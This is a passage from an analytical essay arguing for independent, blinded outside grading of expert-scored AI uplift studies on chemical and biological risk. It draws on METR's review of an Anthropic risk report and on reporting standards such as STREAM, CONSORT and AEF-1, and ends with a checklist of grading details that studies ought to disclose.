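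External graders may have biases of their own, but that is a poor reason to leave all the grading to employees. If the two groups lean in opposite directions, comparing their scores will expose a disagreement that neither group would have noticed alone. Graders from the same organisation or circle of friends may share a bias, so it is better to recruit a panel from more than one.

Outsiders can find mistakes that a developer has missed, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that part, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how people used the model. Anthropic gave METR non-public material as well. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to give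 much evidence about the overall risk.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. An outside review can be useful even when the developer's conclusion is right, because the same weak method could give the wrong answer for the next model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could see what it had objected to.

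This kind of review would have helped Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. The company let outside organisations examine a near-final version of the model for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. The public evidence supports the company's conclusion that the model had probably not reached the higher threshold for weapons. But that conclusion depended heavily on the judgement of a few experts, and only three rated the model's help with chemistry.

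With so few experts, one opinion can decide the result. Under the rule that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview, at least three experts had to give a 4 to signal the higher threshold. If Anthropic had applied that rule to only the three chemistry experts, the one who gave a 0 could have prevented the signal. That expert may have been right. An outside assessor could have judged from the session record, without another trial, whether the 0 reflected the model or an unusual way of using it.

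Finally, the findings have to reach people who can use them. Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 might have been unable to register the fivefold uplift that the company said would add significant risk. The control arm averaged 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require an average of 125% in the AI arm. If the rubric stopped at 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4. Perhaps scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the rubric or its range. Deloitte's graders must have known the range, and publishing it would have settled the question.

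To check the grading of an uplift study, outsiders need the participants' anonymised work, the rubric and the individual scores. Access to a model does not provide these, and outsiders may not need the model at all. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that major AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and raises the question of how to make the results useful.

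### Objections to outside grading

Few people can tell whether a plan for a biological weapon would work, and AI developers have already hired some of them, so a rule against any past connection to a developer could exclude the best graders. But the shortage is easy to exaggerate. The Amazon study recruited 67 expert graders, and not every rubric item needs a rare specialist. A competent biologist can check whether a protocol includes a control sample, while specialists judge whether the whole procedure would succeed. It also makes sense to treat strong ties more strictly than weak ones. Someone who gave a developer one day of paid advice three years ago has less reason to please it than someone who earns half their income from it.

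A second drawback of outside grading is that more people see dangerous documents, though outsiders already read such documents at Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The danger depends much more on how many people see the documents and how securely they are kept than on who employs the readers. An independent grader can work in the developer's secure room, on its computers, and take away only a record of the scores.

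Secrecy justifies withholding the plans more than it justifies withholding information about the grading. An attacker would learn nothing about weapons from reading that four virologists scored every plan without knowing which study arm it came from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, suggests that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party and include a statement from that party in their public report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that public reports specify whether an evaluation was an automated test, an attempt to provoke harmful behaviour or a controlled trial, and omit only the hazardous parts of any example question. Ho and Berg point out that developers have often left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores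 or who tested the model.

Evaluators often have little time before a release. SecureBio had access to test versions of GPT-5.5 for only eight days, from April 2 to April 9, 2026. McCaslin and colleagues warn that teams working to tight commercial schedules are more likely to make errors. Yet scoring is a fairly small part of an uplift study. If an expert needs two hours to score a plan, four outside experts can score 40 plans by working 20 hours each, which is less than three working days. Recruiting them, checking their backgrounds and agreeing on a contract could take months, but a developer can do that before the model exists.

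Rapid AI development creates a different problem, because an evaluation method that suited last year's models may be too easy for this year's. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods used to evaluate them. Neither outside nor in-house graders can fix an outdated task. Studies can partly address this by letting graders report when a rubric no longer separates good plans from excellent ones, and by publishing those comments with the scores.

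Outside grading also costs money, though the amount looks modest beside the cost of the trial. In a study where 50 people each work for 16 hours, participants spend 800 hours producing the plans. Scoring 40 of those plans again, at two hours each, would take 80 hours. Experts may charge more per hour than participants, but the expense is easy to justify if the decision about whether a model needs safeguards depends on the result.

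A stronger objection is that outsiders know the model less well than the developer's staff do. This matters when experts rate a model they have used themselves, because poor prompting can make it look weaker than it is. Developers can share what they know without taking control of the testing. OpenAI advised SecureBio on how to use GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio's testers decided what to do with the advice. METR also received a setup guide for the same model. When graders only score finished work, not knowing the model is an advantage, because they are less likely to be swayed by its reputation and have fewer clues about which study arm the work came from.

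The last objection is that outsiders may not stay independent. After several contracts, a consultancy may depend on the developer almost as much as an employee does. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on its results, which removes the most direct incentive for bias, but the forensic experts favoured the side that hired them even with a fixed fee. Paying graders from a common fund or limiting consecutive contracts would help more, although a three-year limit was not enough for the auditors in Gujarat. The most important protection is probably to have someone other than the developer appoint the graders.

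Most of these objections concern how to organise outside grading, and they do not show that developers should keep grading in-house. They do suggest that demanding full independence for every study would be wasteful. Employees can reasonably grade a small pilot that won't inform a decision. The case for outsiders is strongest when a model is close to a threshold and the score depends on judgement.

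At present, developers largely decide when to use outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum says its member companies use it "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results. A developer may well judge this better than an outsider, because it knows when a model is ready for testing. But it could also exclude outsiders from an assessment in which they were likely to disagree with it. A rule set in advance would make this harder, for example by requiring outside assessment of any model that scores within a certain distance of a threshold.

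### Partial measures

Developers can get some of the benefits of outside grading by, for example, having outsiders regrade a random sample of plans. The outsiders should draw the sample themselves, after the original graders have submitted their scores, so that nobody knows in advance which plans they will check.

Regrading a small sample is a reasonable check on whether a score really clears a fixed bar, but a weak check on the difference between arms. In the earlier example, scores on the 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and two graders' scores for the same work have a correlation of 0.70. If outsiders regrade 20 plans from each arm once, they have an 80% chance of detecting that the original graders were too lenient or too severe overall by about 0.7 points. Favouritism towards one arm would have to be about 1.4 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

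A large gap between the two sets of scores would not show which set is correct, especially if there were only one or two outside graders with their own scoring habits. Researchers should state beforehand how they will handle such a gap. For example, a larger panel could rescore all the work if the gap exceeds 1 point.

In-house graders can also work under a blind controlled by an outside body. That body collects the finished work, replaces the names with codes and keeps the key until the developer has handed over its final scores and a written analysis plan. Employees can then favour one arm only if they guess which work came from it. The outside body also knows that the trial took place, which makes it harder for the developer to hide a result it dislikes, as long as the agreement allows the body to disclose the trial.

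Employees could still mark every plan generously or harshly under this arrangement. To detect that, the outside body could slip in some old plans that independent experts have already scored. Under the same assumptions as before, 20 such plans would give it an 80% chance of noticing a difference in leniency of about 1 point.

The choice between these measures depends on how the developer will use the result. If the developer will compare two arms, having an outside body hold the key protects the comparison at very little cost. If it will compare the AI arm's average with a fixed threshold, lenient grading matters more, so paying outsiders to regrade a sample would be better.

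Several developers could also share a pool of qualified graders, managed by an organisation that none of the developers controls. The organisation would remove anyone with a serious conflict of interest and pick at random from the rest. Experts differ in how leniently they mark, so a developer that picked its own graders could choose lenient ones. Suppose leniency varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a developer knows from past studies how lenient each of ten experts is. Choosing the two most lenient would raise every score by about 1.3 points on average. Two experts picked at random would be as likely to lower the scores as to raise them, typically by about 0.7 points.

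A shared pool would also make results easier to compare across developers. Ho and Berg complain that readers can rarely tell how one company's model would do in another company's test. If the same graders applied one rubric to studies from several developers, a score of 60% would mean much the same in each. The graders could still come to depend on the developers as a group, so a pool partly funded by governments or foundations would be safer.

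Disclosing graders' ties is the cheapest measure. It lets readers look for patterns across studies, such as whether graders with financial ties to a developer tend to find less uplift. But it doesn't correct a biased score, and readers cannot tell from a list of past employers how much those ties changed any score.

### What standards ask about graders

Most existing standards were written for outside organisations, medical trials or tests of AI models on their own, and none exactly fits the graders of an uplift study. The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues is the most specific about people who score answers. Developers following it should describe the sample of graders, how they graded and how closely they agreed. If an AI model did the grading, developers should name the model, explain any changes to it and say whether they compared its scores with those of people or other AI graders.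 They should also report any notable disagreements over what the results mean and how much time there was to interpret them before release.

STREAM's formal criteria cover only benchmarks, in which a model answers questions itself, although an appendix offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Its main checklist has no separate item on whether graders were blind or who paid them. This omission matters more for a trial in which experts compare two arms than for a benchmark with an answer key. A study could meet all three criteria for human graders by reporting that four senior biologists used a detailed rubric and agreed closely, even if all four worked for the developer and knew which arm each participant was in.

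*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* fills much of that gap with items on who was blinded in each role, funding, and conflicts of interest. It also covers whether outsiders could repeat a study's analysis, and cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original results. Repeating the analysis of an expert-graded study requires every individual score, because an average hides which graders disagreed and by how much. Researchers can publish these scores under code numbers without naming the graders or revealing the plans.

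Under the 2025 CONSORT guideline, medical researchers should report who was blinded, including the people who assessed outcomes, and how they were blinded. They should also report the funders' role and the authors' conflicts of interest. A grader in an uplift study is often not an author, so a report could follow this guidance carefully without disclosing that a grader depended on the developer for income.

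The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testing organisations, has a standard for its members' conduct called AEF-1. Under this standard, as SecureBio describes it, evaluators should obtain enough access and resources, minimise conflicts of interest, control their own analysis, explain their methods and protect sensitive information. SecureBio also tells readers when its access was too limited to support a firm judgement, and whether anything it has removed affects the conclusions. These rules make an evaluator more independent of the developer, but none of the practices SecureBio lists concerns blinding. SecureBio's employees did the expert assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they knew which model they were using.

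The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes beyond disclosure. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models for the most serious risks. Exceptions include developers that looked for a suitable evaluator early enough and failed to find one. But hiring an outside evaluator does not guarantee outside grading, because a developer could hire one organisation to run automated tests and still have its own staff score an uplift trial.

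UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. That is also a reason not to treat the use of outside graders as a mark of approval. For now, it is more realistic to expect studies to give readers enough information to judge the grading for themselves. A study that relies on expert scores should disclose:

- how many graders there were and what relevant experience they had, or which model did the grading
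- who selected them, from what group, and whether anyone replaced a grader during the study
- who employed and paid them, whether the pay depended on the result, and what other work they had done for the developer, its competitors or the study's funders
- who wrote the rubric and set the threshold, and whether either changed after the study began
- whether graders knew the arm, the model, the developer or any earlier scores
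- who held the code linking work to arms, when they released it, and how often graders guessed the arm correctly
- how many people scored each piece of work, whether they did so separately, and how far they differed before any discussion
- who could edit or block publication, and whether any deletions affected the conclusions
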